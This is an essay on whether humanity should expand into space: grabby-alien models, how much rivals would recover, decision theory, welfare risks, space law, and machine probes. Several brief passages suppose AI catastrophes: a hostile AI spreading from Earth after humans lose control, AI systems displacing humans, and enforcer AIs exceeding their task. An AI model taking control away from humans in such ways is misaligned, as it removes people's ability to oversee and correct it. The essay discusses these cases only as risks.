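The fact that we see no other civilisations doesn't rule out rivals. If a civilisation two billion light years away began to expand half a billion years ago, light from that expansion has not reached us yet. Other civilisations may also arise later.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates when we would meet "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the regions they control, and keep them unless another grabby civilisation takes over. A civilisation that, like ours, sees no grabby civilisations must have begun before any arrived.

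Hanson and colleagues' model is meant to explain why we exist so early. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly two thousand times as long. In the hard-steps model, the chance that a planet produces a civilisation grows as the time available raised to the power of the number of hard steps. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable for ten times as long has a million times the chance. If planets around long-lived stars can support complex life, nearly all civilisations should arise far in the future. Hanson and colleagues answer that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so new civilisations can arise only early, before the space around them is taken.

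Leaving aside interference from its neighbours, the chance that a grabby civilisation has begun in a given region by time *t* is (*t*/*k*)^*n*. Together with the speed of expansion, *s*, this gives the model three parameters:

- **The power, *n*,** comes from the history of the Earth. The more hard steps there were, the shorter the gaps between them should be. The Earth has about 1.1 billion habitable years left, which suggests about four steps, but life took only about 0.4 billion years to appear, which suggests twelve or more. Hanson and colleagues use six as a middle value and consider anything from 3 to 12 plausible.
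- **The timescale, *k*,** comes from today's date, 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang. They assume that we are equally likely to hold any place in the order in which grabby civilisations begin. Our date counts even if we never expand, just as you could judge a planet's gravity from how high you could jump there, without jumping.
- **The speed, *s*,** comes from the empty sky. At the dates when grabby civilisations typically begin, they already control a third to a half of the universe. If they spread slowly, we would probably see some of their regions, most of them looking far larger than the full Moon. An empty sky is much less surprising if they spread at nearly the speed of light, since we could exist only where none had yet arrived. Hanson and colleagues conclude that they travel at more than half the speed of light.

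With these values, each grabby civilisation ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the larger number is less than 1% of the galaxies within our reach. If humanity expands, it should meet another civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If we stay at home, the others will take more than twice as long to reach us, because they have to cover the whole distance.

Tristan Cook identified a weakness in the model's argument for rivals in *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2022). Hanson and colleagues compare us with two groups. To estimate the number of hard steps, they treat us as typical of life on planets that stay habitable for about as long as the Earth. We are not especially early in that group, because star formation is ending and such planets will produce nearly all their civilisations within about 50 billion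 years. We look early only among civilisations on all planets, including those around long-lived stars. But if we should expect to be typical of that larger group, our early date is evidence against the combination of many hard steps and many long-lived habitable planets. Without that combination, our date needs little explanation. The model also assumes that there were hard steps, which Mills and colleagues doubt.

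*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether we would see other civilisations expanding. Searches for civilisations that use the energy of whole galaxies have found no strong evidence of any, but machines could spread while using far less. If so, another civilisation may already be using some of the stars that look unused. Hanson and colleagues accept that, if the changes were too subtle for astronomers to have noticed, we could no longer infer the speed of expansion from the empty sky.

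### How much others would use

Lukas Finnveden calculated in 2019 how much of the reachable universe humanity would get, and what would happen to that share without us. Finnveden starts with a very wide range for the chance that a planet produces a civilisation able to travel between galaxies. If the chance were too high, somebody would probably have reached the Milky Way by now. If it were very low, there would be few observers like us, which is evidence against a very low chance under the self-indication assumption. Together, these considerations suggest that civilisations are about as common as they could be without making their absence here too surprising.

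Finnveden then simulated a region of about 400 billion galaxies, using 100,000 points to represent them. Civilisations appeared at random, at a rate that depended on how many planets had formed, and spread at 80% of the speed of light. The first civilisation to reach a point kept it. The simulation ran until about 60 billion years after the Big Bang, and Finnveden compared when civilisations reached each point with when ships leaving the Earth now would arrive.

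On average, humanity arrives first in about 5% of the region it could reach, and other civilisations have already taken the rest. Without humanity, others would eventually take 64% of that 5%, and the remaining 36% would go unused. Humanity's absence would leave only about 1.8% of the whole reachable region empty. The share of the 5% that others would take varied from about 50% to 80% under different assumptions about travel, planet formation and the time civilisations take to develop.

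At the median estimate of how common civilisations are, humanity gets only 0.5% of the region, and others would eventually reach nearly all of that. The average share is higher because humanity gets much more if civilisations are rarer.

Cook's model has eight uncertain quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, how long planets can stay habitable, how fast civilisations expand and what fraction do. Cook updates their probabilities using when we appeared, the age of the Earth, how long it will stay habitable and the absence of visible grabby civilisations. The result depends mainly on what we infer from our own existence. The table gives the weight given to humanity being alone in the observable universe, under the middle of Cook's three sets of starting assumptions.

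| Approach | Weight on being alone |
|---|---|
| Self-indication assumption | less than 0.1% |
| Total view, counting the choices of our exact copies | 0.2% |
| Self-sampling assumption, comparing us with observers in civilisations that have not expanded | 85% |
| Average view, counting the choices of our exact copies | 89% |

The second and fourth rows are weights for making decisions rather than ordinary probabilities. The figures of 85% and 89% also depend on doubts about whether planets around long-lived stars are habitable. Cook thinks that if we were certain these planets could support advanced life, rivals would be likely even under the self-sampling assumption.

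A series of forum posts from 2025 uses these results to estimate the share of resources that others would recover. Its introduction, *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, defines the "Civ-Saturation Hypothesis" as the idea that others will claim most of the resources whether or not humanity expands. A later post gives a conservative estimate of 64% and a best guess of 84%. The 64% is 100% minus Finnveden's 36%. The 84% is approximate because it comes from measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs, which show an average loss of about 16%. Stars would also burn fuel before the others arrived, which would reduce the 84% to about 79% by the post's rough guess.

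### Why the answer depends on decision theory

Both estimates include the choices of exact copies of us elsewhere. A large enough universe would contain many such copies, who see what we see and choose what we choose. Under evidential decision theory we count their choices along with ours, while under causal decision theory we count only our own.

An invented example shows how much this matters. Two possibilities are equally likely:

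- Civilisations are rare. Ours is the only one of its kind and could settle 100 galaxies, all of which would otherwise stay empty.
- Civilisations are common. There are 1,000 copies of ours, far apart, and each could settle ten galaxies. Without them, different civilisations would take nine of every ten.

Under causal decision theory, our choice affects 100 galaxies if civilisations are rare and ten if they are common. Across both cases, others would recover nine of these 110 galaxies, or about 8%. Under evidential decision theory, we also count the choices of our copies, so if civilisations are common, 1,000 copies affect 10,000 galaxies. Across both cases, others would then recover 9,000 of 10,100 galaxies, or about 89%. Causal decision theory combined with the self-indication assumption also gives 89%, because the assumption makes the case with 1,000 copies 1,000 times as likely.

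Without the copies, the 2025 analysis puts the share that others would recover below 1% under Finnveden's starting assumptions and below 50% under Cook's. Rivals therefore matter little under Finnveden's assumptions but could still matter under Cook's.

According to the analysis, someone unsure which decision theory is right may end up following evidential decision theory, because it multiplies the stakes by the number of copies. People who reject fanaticism have a similar reason to resist this argument.

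Causal decision theory doesn't exclude one kind of rival. Hanson pointed out that if humans died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and expand. On Ord's figures for delay, a successor certain to set out within a billion years could recover about 80% of what we would have settled, even in an otherwise empty universe. If the chance of such a successor were 10%, the expected recovery would be about 8%. That chance is low if the evolution of humans was a hard step, but could be much higher if Mills and colleagues are right that it wasn't.

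*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* reproduces a 2023 exchange in which MacAskill said one could reasonably give another technological species a 90% chance of evolving here, and aliens a 90% chance of settling the same star systems. Ord replied that we are more likely to be alone in the region we can affect, but that rivals are plausible enough to be worth analysing.

### Whether aliens would use the resources as well as we would

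If aliens recovered the resources but did nothing valuable with them, we would lose as much as if the galaxies stayed empty. The table shows how much of the value of human expansion remains after subtracting what aliens would have achieved.

| Value of a galaxy that aliens settle | If others recover 64% | If others recover 84% |
|---|---|---|
| The same as ours | 36% | 16% |
| Half of ours | 68% | 58% |
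| Nothing | 100% | 100% |
| As bad as ours is good | 164% | 184% |

The forum series guesses that alien civilisations would produce 95% to 99% as much value as ours would from the same resources, but it uses a more cautious 90%. Combined with the 84%, this means others would replace about three quarters of the value of human expansion.

Its main argument for the "Civ-Similarity Hypothesis" is that we know very little about how a civilisation's origins affect what it does millions of years later. Unless we have evidence that humanity is unusual, we should expect it to do about as well as other civilisations. Similar pressures may also shape every species that travels between stars. Animals elsewhere would benefit from feeling pleasure when they eat and pain when they are hurt. Cooperation can evolve wherever individuals help their relatives, return favours or care about their reputations,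 and a species that couldn't cooperate would struggle to build starships.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that what we would value after careful reflection probably depends partly on human culture and the human brain, so our descendants are more likely than aliens to create what we would consider good. Brian Tomasik thinks humans may also be unusually compassionate. A species like bonobos might do better than us, but one like chimpanzees would probably do worse.

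Human history gives mixed evidence about how well we would use these resources. Anthony DiGiovanni notes that people have extended moral concern from their own tribe to strangers and, in part, to other animals, but have also committed genocides and built factory farms. We have no other technological species to compare this with. Humans might also create more suffering than aliens, because the minds we made would be more like our own. Aliens who cared about entirely different things might produce less of both what we value and what we abhor.

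Ignorance about aliens is a good reason not to assume that they would be much worse than us, but it hardly supports a figure of 95%. On the views that Forethought calls fussy, very few futures are nearly as good as the best one. Suppose 2% of civilisations descended from humans would create such a future, compared with 1% of alien civilisations, and the rest would create almost nothing of value. Alien civilisations would then create half as much value as ours on average. Small differences in values can therefore matter a great deal, and we have at least one reason to expect such a difference in our favour.

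We can also influence what humans do with the galaxies, whereas we have little or no influence over aliens. This is a reason to improve our own future, and it is consistent with the similarity hypothesis, which is about averages. *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient* explicitly rejects the idea that we should destroy ourselves and hope that aliens settle the region.

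Some catastrophes would prevent aliens, as well as humans, from using the resources. *Alien colonization of Earth's impact*, a forum post, describes a scenario with one advanced civilisation for every hundred galaxies. If a pandemic killed everyone here, a neighbour could eventually settle our hundred galaxies. A hostile AI that spread from the Earth would probably take them and keep the neighbour out. If the AI's use of them had no value, and aliens' use had as much value as ours, preventing the AI catastrophe would be about three times as valuable as preventing the pandemic on Finnveden's figures, and about six times on the 84% estimate. A commenter replied that not every AI catastrophe would produce an AI that expands and keeps others out.

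The forum series therefore suggests giving early AI systems a preference against settling space, so that if humans lost control of them, the systems would at least leave the galaxies for other civilisations.

### What the filter implies about rivals

In Verendel and Häggström's formula, the number of civilisations that spread depends on *p* × *q*, the whole filter, whereas humanity's own chance of spreading depends only on *q*, the part still ahead. Suppose the observable universe has 10^22 suitable planets. If *p* is 10^-2 and *q* is 10^-20, or the reverse, we should expect about one civilisation to spread. The reachable universe has less than 5% of the volume of the observable universe, so in both cases the chance that somebody else will ever settle a given galaxy is only about 5%. But humanity's own chance of expanding is 1% if *q* is 10^-2 and almost zero if *q* is 10^-20.

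If the filter lies ahead and stops nearly everyone, most of the resources would go unused without us. Expansion would add almost its full value if we managed it, though we probably wouldn't. Hanson and colleagues show that if even one civilisation that never expanded has existed in our galaxy, we should expect fewer than about one in 10,000 civilisations to become grabby. Anyone who thinks humanity has a good chance of expanding should therefore expect to find no one else in the Milky Way.

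If the filter lies behind us and we are early, what is lost depends on how rare we are. Suppose that civilisations arise independently and that, on average, *m* others could eventually reach a given galaxy. The chance that at least one could reach it is 1 − e^(−*m*).

| Average number able to reach a galaxy | Chance that somebody would use it |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 10 | more than 99.99% |

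A thousandfold change in how rare civilisations are is the difference between an almost empty universe and an almost full one, and our uncertainty about the origin of life spans a far wider range. The absence of aliens here rules out most of the scenarios in which the universe is crowded. Without the self-indication assumption, most of the remaining probability is on a nearly empty universe, which is why Sandberg and colleagues think we are probably alone. The self-indication assumption instead favours the most crowded universes in which we would still see no aliens.

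Cook describes two worlds that show how the filter and the stakes interact. In the world that best fits our observations, only 2.5% of civilisations at our stage expand. A volume the size of the observable universe has about 7,000 grabby civilisations, and one from Earth would get about 0.1% of the region it could affect. A total utilitarian who counts copies should give more weight to worlds where each copy has more to gain. In one such world, 90% of civilisations at our stage expand, the same volume has only about 150 grabby civilisations, and one from Earth would get 31% of the region it could affect.

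Rivals reduce the added value of expansion much more than the value of survival near home. In the earlier example, a safety programme that raised the chance of survival by ten percentage points added about 50,000 units if value kept growing with resources. If other civilisations would recover 84% of the resources and use them as well as we would, the same programme adds only about 8,100 units. If value levels off, it adds about 100 units with or without rivals.

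## Whether to seek expansion or settle for survival near home

Suppose humanity survives its present dangers and can either spread to other stars or live near home for as long as possible. The choice then depends only on the value that expansion would add. On the total view, that value could be enormous, but it would be negative if the larger future contained enough misery.

### The welfare case for settlement

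Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, compares futures mainly by the welfare of all conscious beings in them, human or not. Most of the beings who could ever live would live beyond the Earth. If their lives would be good, staying home gives up most of the possible welfare.

Whether the larger future is better depends on two ratios that Gottlieb takes from Althaus. One is how much happiness we expect for each unit of suffering. The other is how much happiness it takes to make up for a unit of suffering, which is a moral question. Althaus suggests answering it by asking how many people would have to live in a utopia before you would be willing to create a world where 100 others suffer extremely. If your answer is 10,000, you think it takes a hundred wonderful lives to make up for one terrible one.

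In an invented example, a civilisation that stays near home produces 50 units of happiness and one unit of suffering, and expansion multiplies both by a million.

| Happiness needed to make up for one unit of suffering | Value near home | Value with expansion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49 | 49 million |
| 10 | 40 | 40 million |
| 100 | −50 | −50 million |

People who agree about everything the future will contain can therefore disagree about whether expansion would be wonderful or terrible.

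Gottlieb expects the balance of happiness over suffering to improve. Much of the suffering that people cause is a by-product of getting something else cheaply. Few people who eat chicken want chickens to suffer, and lab-grown meat could give them the same taste without that suffering. Settlers would have an extra reason to develop it, since raising cows and pigs in a space colony would be impractical.

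Gottlieb also answers a list of dangers from Deudney, a critic of space expansion. Besides war and the misuse of asteroids, Deudney fears that settlers would abandon limits on dangerous technology, live under tyrants, turn into new species, and invent things whose dangers nobody can foresee. Gottlieb replies that each danger must be compared with what would happen if everyone stayed on Earth. For example, people will probably alter their bodies and build powerful AI even if nobody leaves. The reply is weaker on tyranny. Gottlieb expects early colonies to restrict freedom heavily, and suggests that people there should not judge their liberties by Earth's standards. But whatever standards they use, they would find it hard to remove a government that controls their air supply.

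Some settlers might have worse lives than people on Earth. In an example from Kovic, ten billion people on Earth live about as well as today. Two billion on Venus have chronic breathing problems after a failed attempt to make the planet habitable, and 500,000 on Mars are even sicker because of radiation. If the settlers' lives are still worth living, this future is better on the total view than one in which nobody left Earth, but worse on a view based on average welfare. When pressed, Gottlieb says we should colonise space, but is not especially confident about it.

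### The comparison with opposition to new housing

Refusing a large future to protect present comfort looks similar to opposing new housing nearby. Homeowners often oppose it because they expect noisier streets and crowded parks, and the people who would move in have no vote there. In the same way, existing people have all the power over whether to expand, and possible future people have none. A civilisation might also work hard to prevent its own extinction but never miss the people it could have added, just as residents who would fight a plan to bulldoze their neighbourhood rarely campaign for it to double in size.

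But comfort and growth hardly conflict at this scale. The Milky Way has enough stars to give each person alive today about twelve solar systems, and some 20 billion other galaxies would remain. People who wanted a small future would probably have motives other than comfort. They might find an untouched universe beautiful, or feel uneasy about keeping a dozen stars each while vast crowds lived on very little.

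A crowded future could also be worse for the people in it. If most of them wanted a planet to themselves, many would have to go without. The total view implies that a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a small and very happy one, which philosophers call the repugnant conclusion. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has an unselfish reason to limit growth. But the trade-off between population size and quality of life might be mild, since a larger population could produce more art and science, and digital people might choose tastes that take few resources to satisfy.

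The comparison is weakest where it treats possible people like would-be neighbours. A family that can't find a home is worse off, but someone who is never created doesn't exist to be worse off. Gottlieb quotes the philosopher John Broome, who says that if a person had never lived, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. On a strict person-affecting view, a civilisation wrongs no one by staying small. The comparison is convincing only to people who already think, as Gottlieb does, that adding happy lives makes the world better.

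### How a larger future could be worse

Brauner and Grosse-Holz begin *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* by asking what would happen if humanity spread across space much as it is now. For every human alive, there are three to four farmed land animals, about 13 farmed fish, and at least a hundred million insects and spiders. Most farmed animals live in factory farms, and many small wild animals die painful deaths soon after birth. Settlers might take animals with them for food or to make other planets habitable.

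Whether this future would be good depends on how much each animal counts. In Brauner and Grosse-Holz's model, the result is positive if they weight each being by its number of neurons, and negative if they use the square root of that number. Suppose each settler takes along 10,000 animals, each with a millionth as many neurons as a human. Together, the animals count for a hundredth of a person when weighted by neurons, but for ten people when weighted by the square root, in which case their misery could easily outweigh the settler's happiness.

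But people a million years from now are unlikely to live as we do, so Brauner and Grosse-Holz also make a more general argument. Those in control of the future might want what we would want after careful reflection, things we don't care about, or exactly what we would hate. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the last is much less likely than the other two, because there are countless possible goals and very few are the opposite of ours. They also expect powerful beings to look after themselves, so expansion should produce more that we would call good than bad.

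The main danger in this argument is that future civilisations might create enormous numbers of digital minds for work, experiments or entertainment without caring how those minds felt. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think that a little kindness could make up for a lot of this indifference, because minds designed to be happy would produce far more welfare from the same resources than minds designed to work. Suppose a civilisation spends 90% of its resources on workers whose lives are slightly bad, worth −1 for each 1% of resources, and 1% on blissful minds worth 100. The total is 100 − 90 = 10. But the total would fall to zero if another 0.1% went to minds that suffered as intensely as the blissful minds enjoyed themselves.

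From this, Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that expansion is positive on most views that judge futures by welfare, though not on those that give far more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. They argue that reducing extinction risk is good in expectation on an even wider range of views. If humans died out, another species or an uncontrolled AI might take our place and do worse. Work to prevent extinction also tends to prevent smaller disasters and help countries cooperate.

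Jacy Reese Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, doubts that the expected value of expansion is high. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great* (2022), Anthis scored about twenty arguments on both sides and combined the scores by several methods. The total was highly negative about 30% of the time, weakly negative 40%, weakly positive 30%, and almost never highly positive. The scores are subjective guesses, and Anthis advises readers to treat them with great caution.

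Anthis accepts that people mostly want good things, but points out that factory farming is one of the largest sources of suffering today, though hardly anyone intended that suffering. Moral progress has mostly helped humans, many of whom could resist, bargain or make themselves useful as allies. Small digital minds owned by somebody else might be unable to do any of this. A civilisation might also hold them hostage, threatening to torture millions of simulated people unless a rival gave up some of its stars.

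Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue well against expecting a future full of deliberate cruelty, but less convincingly about neglect, which already causes suffering on a huge scale. Anthis concludes that, before humanity spreads, we should make sure the future we would build is worth living in, and that we should shift some effort from preventing extinction to this.

### Leaving the decision to wiser successors

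If we can't tell whether expansion would be good, we could try to survive so that our descendants can decide. They will know more about the universe and about minds, and they can stay at home if expansion looks harmful.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz think the ability to call off a harmful expansion adds only moderately to the value of preventing extinction. To use it, our descendants would need better values than ours or a better understanding of what expansion would bring. They would also have to act on their conclusions despite strong economic reasons to expand, and prevent every group from leaving. A civilisation capable of all this would probably have expanded with fairly good results anyway, while the indifferent or malicious ones that do most harm would never choose to stop. In a model where the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, the ability to call off expansion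 adds just 0.07.

Anthis goes further and calls the argument circular. People who doubt that survival is good expect humanity to use its power badly, so assuring them that humanity will use it well assumes the very point they dispute. Anthis adds that expansion has no "off switch", since nobody could easily stop it once self-copying probes had spread to other stars.

These objections apply to the argument that humanity should survive because survival lets it defer the decision. If we assume that humanity will survive, the last objection becomes a reason to wait before expanding. A civilisation that stays home can still leave later, with little loss even after a million years, but it cannot recall probes once it has launched them. However, waiting does not improve the people in charge, and a cruel government that took over in the meantime could launch the probes itself.

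Even a well-meaning civilisation might be unable to control its colonies. Gottlieb reports an estimate, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can't hold together if messages take more than about three months to reach its furthest parts. A message to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take at least 4.2 years. If a billion settled star systems each had a one-in-a-million chance of turning into a place of mass torture, we should expect a thousand such places, and their neighbours might be too far away to stop them.

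Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes delaying expansion until every probe can carry a superintelligent AI that enforces a short list of rules. The AI would stop the colony from creating astronomical suffering, seizing other colonies' property or risking the destruction of the universe, and it would block any new probe that did not carry a copy of the AI. Otherwise the colonists could live as they liked. In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* (2025), JordanStone likewise thinks controls may have to be in place before the first launch.

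The proposal would replace many small dangers with one large one. A bad rule could become permanent everywhere, and a single fault in the enforcers' design could affect every colony at once. The enforcers would also have to watch at least every large factory and computer. Forethought would probably oppose the proposal unless somebody could guarantee that the enforcers would never exceed their narrow task, which nobody can do today.

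### Preserving Earth and transforming the rest

Many of the most ambitious ideas for using space don't involve human settlers. If the aim is to create as much welfare as possible, human bodies are probably not the best use of matter. A planet rebuilt as one vast, happy mind might contain far more welfare than a planet full of people. The same reasoning seems to imply that we should rebuild the Earth too, even though we live on it.

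In *Earth-Cosmos Binary*, Baum and Owe (2022) propose a compromise that would keep the Earth and its surroundings for humans and other living things and transform the rest of the reachable universe into whatever has the greatest moral value. Neither side would give up much. Even if the protected region were the entire Milky Way, people who wanted to transform everything would lose only about one 20-billionth of the galaxies. The plan would also provide some insurance if, for example, an AI misunderstood its instructions and filled space with smiling faces instead of happy minds. The Earth would survive if the AI respected the boundary.

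The plan does less for people who value untouched nature. The philosopher Holmes Rolston finds value in natural processes even where nothing is alive, because they are the source of everything that exists, including life. Baum and Owe reply that turning the Earth into a dead planet would be almost unthinkable, so turning dead planets into Earths must be good. This doesn't follow, because killing everything on Earth would harm billions of creatures, while leaving a dead planet alone harms nobody. Someone can condemn the killing without thinking we have a duty to bring dead planets to life.

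Gottlieb answers that a lifeless world can't have rights, and that microbes have no welfare because they aren't conscious. Settlers who found microbes on Mars might wait for scientists to study them, but not forever. Gottlieb would still object to a roller coaster around Olympus Mons, the giant Martian volcano, because it would show a lack of respect.

One version of Baum and Owe's plan adds reserves, like national parks, around other inhabited or remarkable places. That should satisfy someone who cares about particular worlds, but not someone who wants nature left alone on the largest scale, because most galaxies would still be rebuilt. Leaving half the galaxies untouched would be fairer, but on the total view it would halve the value that expansion adds.

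If value levels off so that a happy solar system already has most of the value any future could have, transforming other galaxies adds so little that even a modest concern for nature could be enough reason to leave them alone.

### If settlement is out of reach

The argument so far assumes that somebody can settle other worlds, but nobody has shown that people can live beyond Earth without constant supplies from it. A colony would have to produce its own air, food, medicine and spare parts for generations. Nobody has run a fully self-supporting settlement for decades at the top of Mount Everest or ten metres under the sea, though either would be far easier than one on Mars.

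Enthusiasts reply that people have always dismissed things that later happened, but they leave out the ideas that came to nothing. They also say that anything physics allows will happen eventually, which is wrong if time is limited. A camera with three million pixels could take about 10^21,700,000 different pictures. Physics allows all of them, but at a billion pictures a second, the camera would take only about 3 × 10^29 in the ten trillion years before stars stop forming.

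Launching things into space has become much cheaper. Gottlieb compares the space shuttle's cost of $54,500 per kilogram with SpaceX's target of $10 per kilogram for its Starship rocket. But cheaper launches only help people get to space, and Gottlieb cites an estimate that it would take at least a century to build a Martian colony that could feed a million people.

Machines might be able to settle other star systems even if people can't. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says the first ships would need to carry only enough information and equipment to start a new civilisation, with no living humans aboard. Accelerating ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light would take less energy than the Sun puts out in a minute. That answers doubts about energy, but nobody has yet built a machine that can reproduce itself from raw rock.

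If neither people nor machines can ever settle other stars, the prospect of expansion adds nothing to the value of preventing extinction, but the value that comes from life near home remains in full. Spending on starships would be wasted, and humanity would have to make the most of the billion or so years that the Earth has left. There would also be no danger of spreading misery across the galaxy. Other civilisations would be unable to expand either, so the absence of any sign of them would be no reason to expect disaster.

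On the total view, ordinary doubt does not justify these conclusions, because even a one-in-a-million chance of filling the reachable universe would account for nearly all the expected value of survival. Someone who thinks that value levels off, or who gives no weight to tiny chances, can give the practical doubts their usual weight.

### What could be done now

*Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney, 2023) asks whether promoting space settlement today could do more good than the best ways of helping people alive now. It argues that on Earth, faster economic growth probably just means welfare reaches its limit sooner. Settling space sooner would raise that limit, because fewer galaxies would have drifted out of reach. The paper suggests funding new forms of propulsion and test bases on the Moon and Mars.

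Waiting loses such a small share of the total that speed is a weak reason to spend money now. Raising the chance that humanity settles space at all is a stronger reason. Greaves and Tarsney count never leaving the Earth as an existential catastrophe, even if humanity lived there happily for hundreds of millions of years. To make settlement more likely, people could support attractive portrayals of life in space, or laws that let every country gain from settlement.

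Greaves and Tarsney find it highly likely that some work of this kind could plausibly beat anything achievable in the near future, but they don't estimate how much a given sum would achieve. They also explain that extinction is an unusually good target because it is permanent, so preventing it has a lasting effect. By contrast, a culture's enthusiasm for space can fade within a generation, and a film that inspires people today may have no influence on a decision their descendants make in a thousand years.

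Laws might last longer, and the present ones are unclear. Under the Outer Space Treaty, outer space is "not subject to national appropriation". *Star Wars*, an essay from Common Wealth, a think tank that wants space to remain common property, describes a dispute over whether this rule also stops companies from owning what they dig up. According to O'Brien, in *Is outer space a de jure common-pool resource?*, the United States, Japan and Luxembourg have given their citizens property rights in resources they extract. Signatories of the Artemis Accords, a set of principles for activity in space, agree that extraction is not in itself a claim to territory.

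In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests temporarily restricting claims to space resources. A country or company that captured most of the Sun's energy could overpower everyone else without attacking them. If star systems are also easy to defend, whoever reaches them first might keep them forever. Countries could ban the ownership or use of certain space resources, or require international approval for it. The ban could begin only when needed, for example once AI had started to improve itself very rapidly or the space economy had reached 1% of the size of Earth's. MacAskill also proposes that new space laws include a clause requiring international agreement for travel beyond the solar system or claims to anything there.

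A ban on expansion would work only if the countries able to break it chose to obey. *Space governance*, a guide by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggests that agreement may be easiest on questions that are not yet urgent, such as settlement beyond the solar system. No country can yet settle there, so none would give up much by signing.

The opposite danger is that a ban never ends. Ćirković warns in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that taking the arguments against settlement too seriously may delay or prevent a flourishing future. MacAskill would therefore have major new laws expire unless governments renew them, perhaps every 20 years. Intelsat, the first global satellite communications network, offers a precedent. Its founders began with interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join, and replaced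 them with permanent ones nine years later.

On the total view, ensuring that a temporary ban on expansion ends matters far more than keeping it short. A 20-year ban would put about one in 250 million of the reachable galaxies out of range. If it also had a 1% chance of becoming permanent, that risk would reduce the expected added value of expansion by 1%, which is 2.5 million times the loss from the delay. The ban would still be worthwhile if it raised that value by more than 1%, for instance by giving people time to agree on how to protect the minds that settlers might create.

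## Whether it matters if humans or AI systems do the expanding

The settlers might be artificial minds, or there might be no settlers, only machines following instructions from home. Expansion could take at least four forms.

| Who or what leaves | Who decides how to use the stars | Whose welfare is at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Biological settlers | The settlers | The settlers, and any animals or digital minds they create |
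| Human minds run on computers | The digital people | The digital people, if computers can be conscious |
| AI probes acting for a human civilisation | Humans at home | People at home, any minds the probes create, and perhaps the probes |
| AI systems that have displaced humans | The AI systems | The AI systems and any minds they create, if these can be conscious |

One form of expansion can turn into another. Probes could carry human genes as data and raise people on arrival. Digital people could edit themselves until we would hardly recognise them as human. Probes built to serve us could keep going after we had died out. Two differences matter most for the value of the future. Computers could support far more minds than bodies could, and humans have lost control only in the last case.

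### Why distance favours machines

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out how a civilisation could send probes to every galaxy within its reach. Each probe would carry a replicator, a self-copying machine like those Bostrom describes, which could also build anything else it had plans for. Armstrong and Sandberg assume the replicator could weigh 30 grams, including its AI and arms. An acorn, which can weigh as little as a gram, builds a whole tree. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, the weight of a cautious design from 1980. A spaceship carrying several couples, life support and a factory could also reproduce itself, but it would weigh thousands of tonnes.

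Weight matters because a ship has to stop. A launcher at home can provide its speed, but the ship must carry the fuel for slowing down, and more fuel to slow down that fuel. If *v* is the speed it has to lose and *u* is the effective speed of its exhaust, both as fractions of the speed of light, then

mass at launch / mass on arrival = e^(artanh(*v*)/*u*),

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. For a nuclear fission rocket, *u* is about 0.04. To stop from half the speed of light, it needs about a thousand tonnes at launch for every kilogram that arrives. That makes about 30 tonnes for a 30-gram replicator, and about five billion tonnes for a 5,000-tonne ship full of people. Stopping from 80% of the speed of light would take a million times as much again.

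The table shows the speed that Armstrong and Sandberg chose for each kind of rocket. A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would power the launches, and the last two columns show how long the swarm would take to power all the launches, including those of spares for probes lost on the way.

| Rocket for stopping | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass with a 30-gram replicator | Galaxies within reach | Time with 30-gram replicators | Time with 500-tonne replicators |
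|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
| None | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

The last row is realistic only for the most distant galaxies, because the expansion of space would have slowed the probes by the time they arrived. The totals are lower than Ord's 20 billion partly because Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies.

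Passengers would also have to survive the journey. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. At 80% of the speed of light, a ship would take about 3.1 million years to get there, or 1.9 million years by its own clocks. A machine could shut down for most of that time. At half the speed of light, a trip to the nearest star beyond the Sun would take only about eight years, so distance is a much weaker objection to sending people there.

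If computers can run human minds, those minds could travel as lightly as AI systems. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a brain's connections would fill about 100 terabytes. At the density of DNA, one gram could store about a million such minds. At the highest density they consider reasonable, a gram of diamond could hold the population of Britain along with nearly all the world's data. Distance is therefore a reason to send machines rather than human bodies, but not a reason to prefer AI systems to digital people.

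Building the solar collectors quickly also requires machines, because no human workforce could grow fast enough. In Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury powers the first mining machines. The machines turn the planet into more collectors, which power more mining. If each batch of material takes five years to put to use, the machines dismantle the planet in 31 years, most of it in the last four.

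Nobody has built a machine like this. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that engineers will eventually be able to do anything nature does, and to automate any task. They consider their assumptions about rocket efficiency and dust the weakest parts of the design. A dust grain weighing about a trillionth of a kilogram could destroy a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light, so their plan sends 40 probes to each galaxy. The number needed grows exponentially as dust increases. With ten times as much dust, the most distant galaxies would need about 700 trillion probes each.

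### Machines in SpaceX's plans

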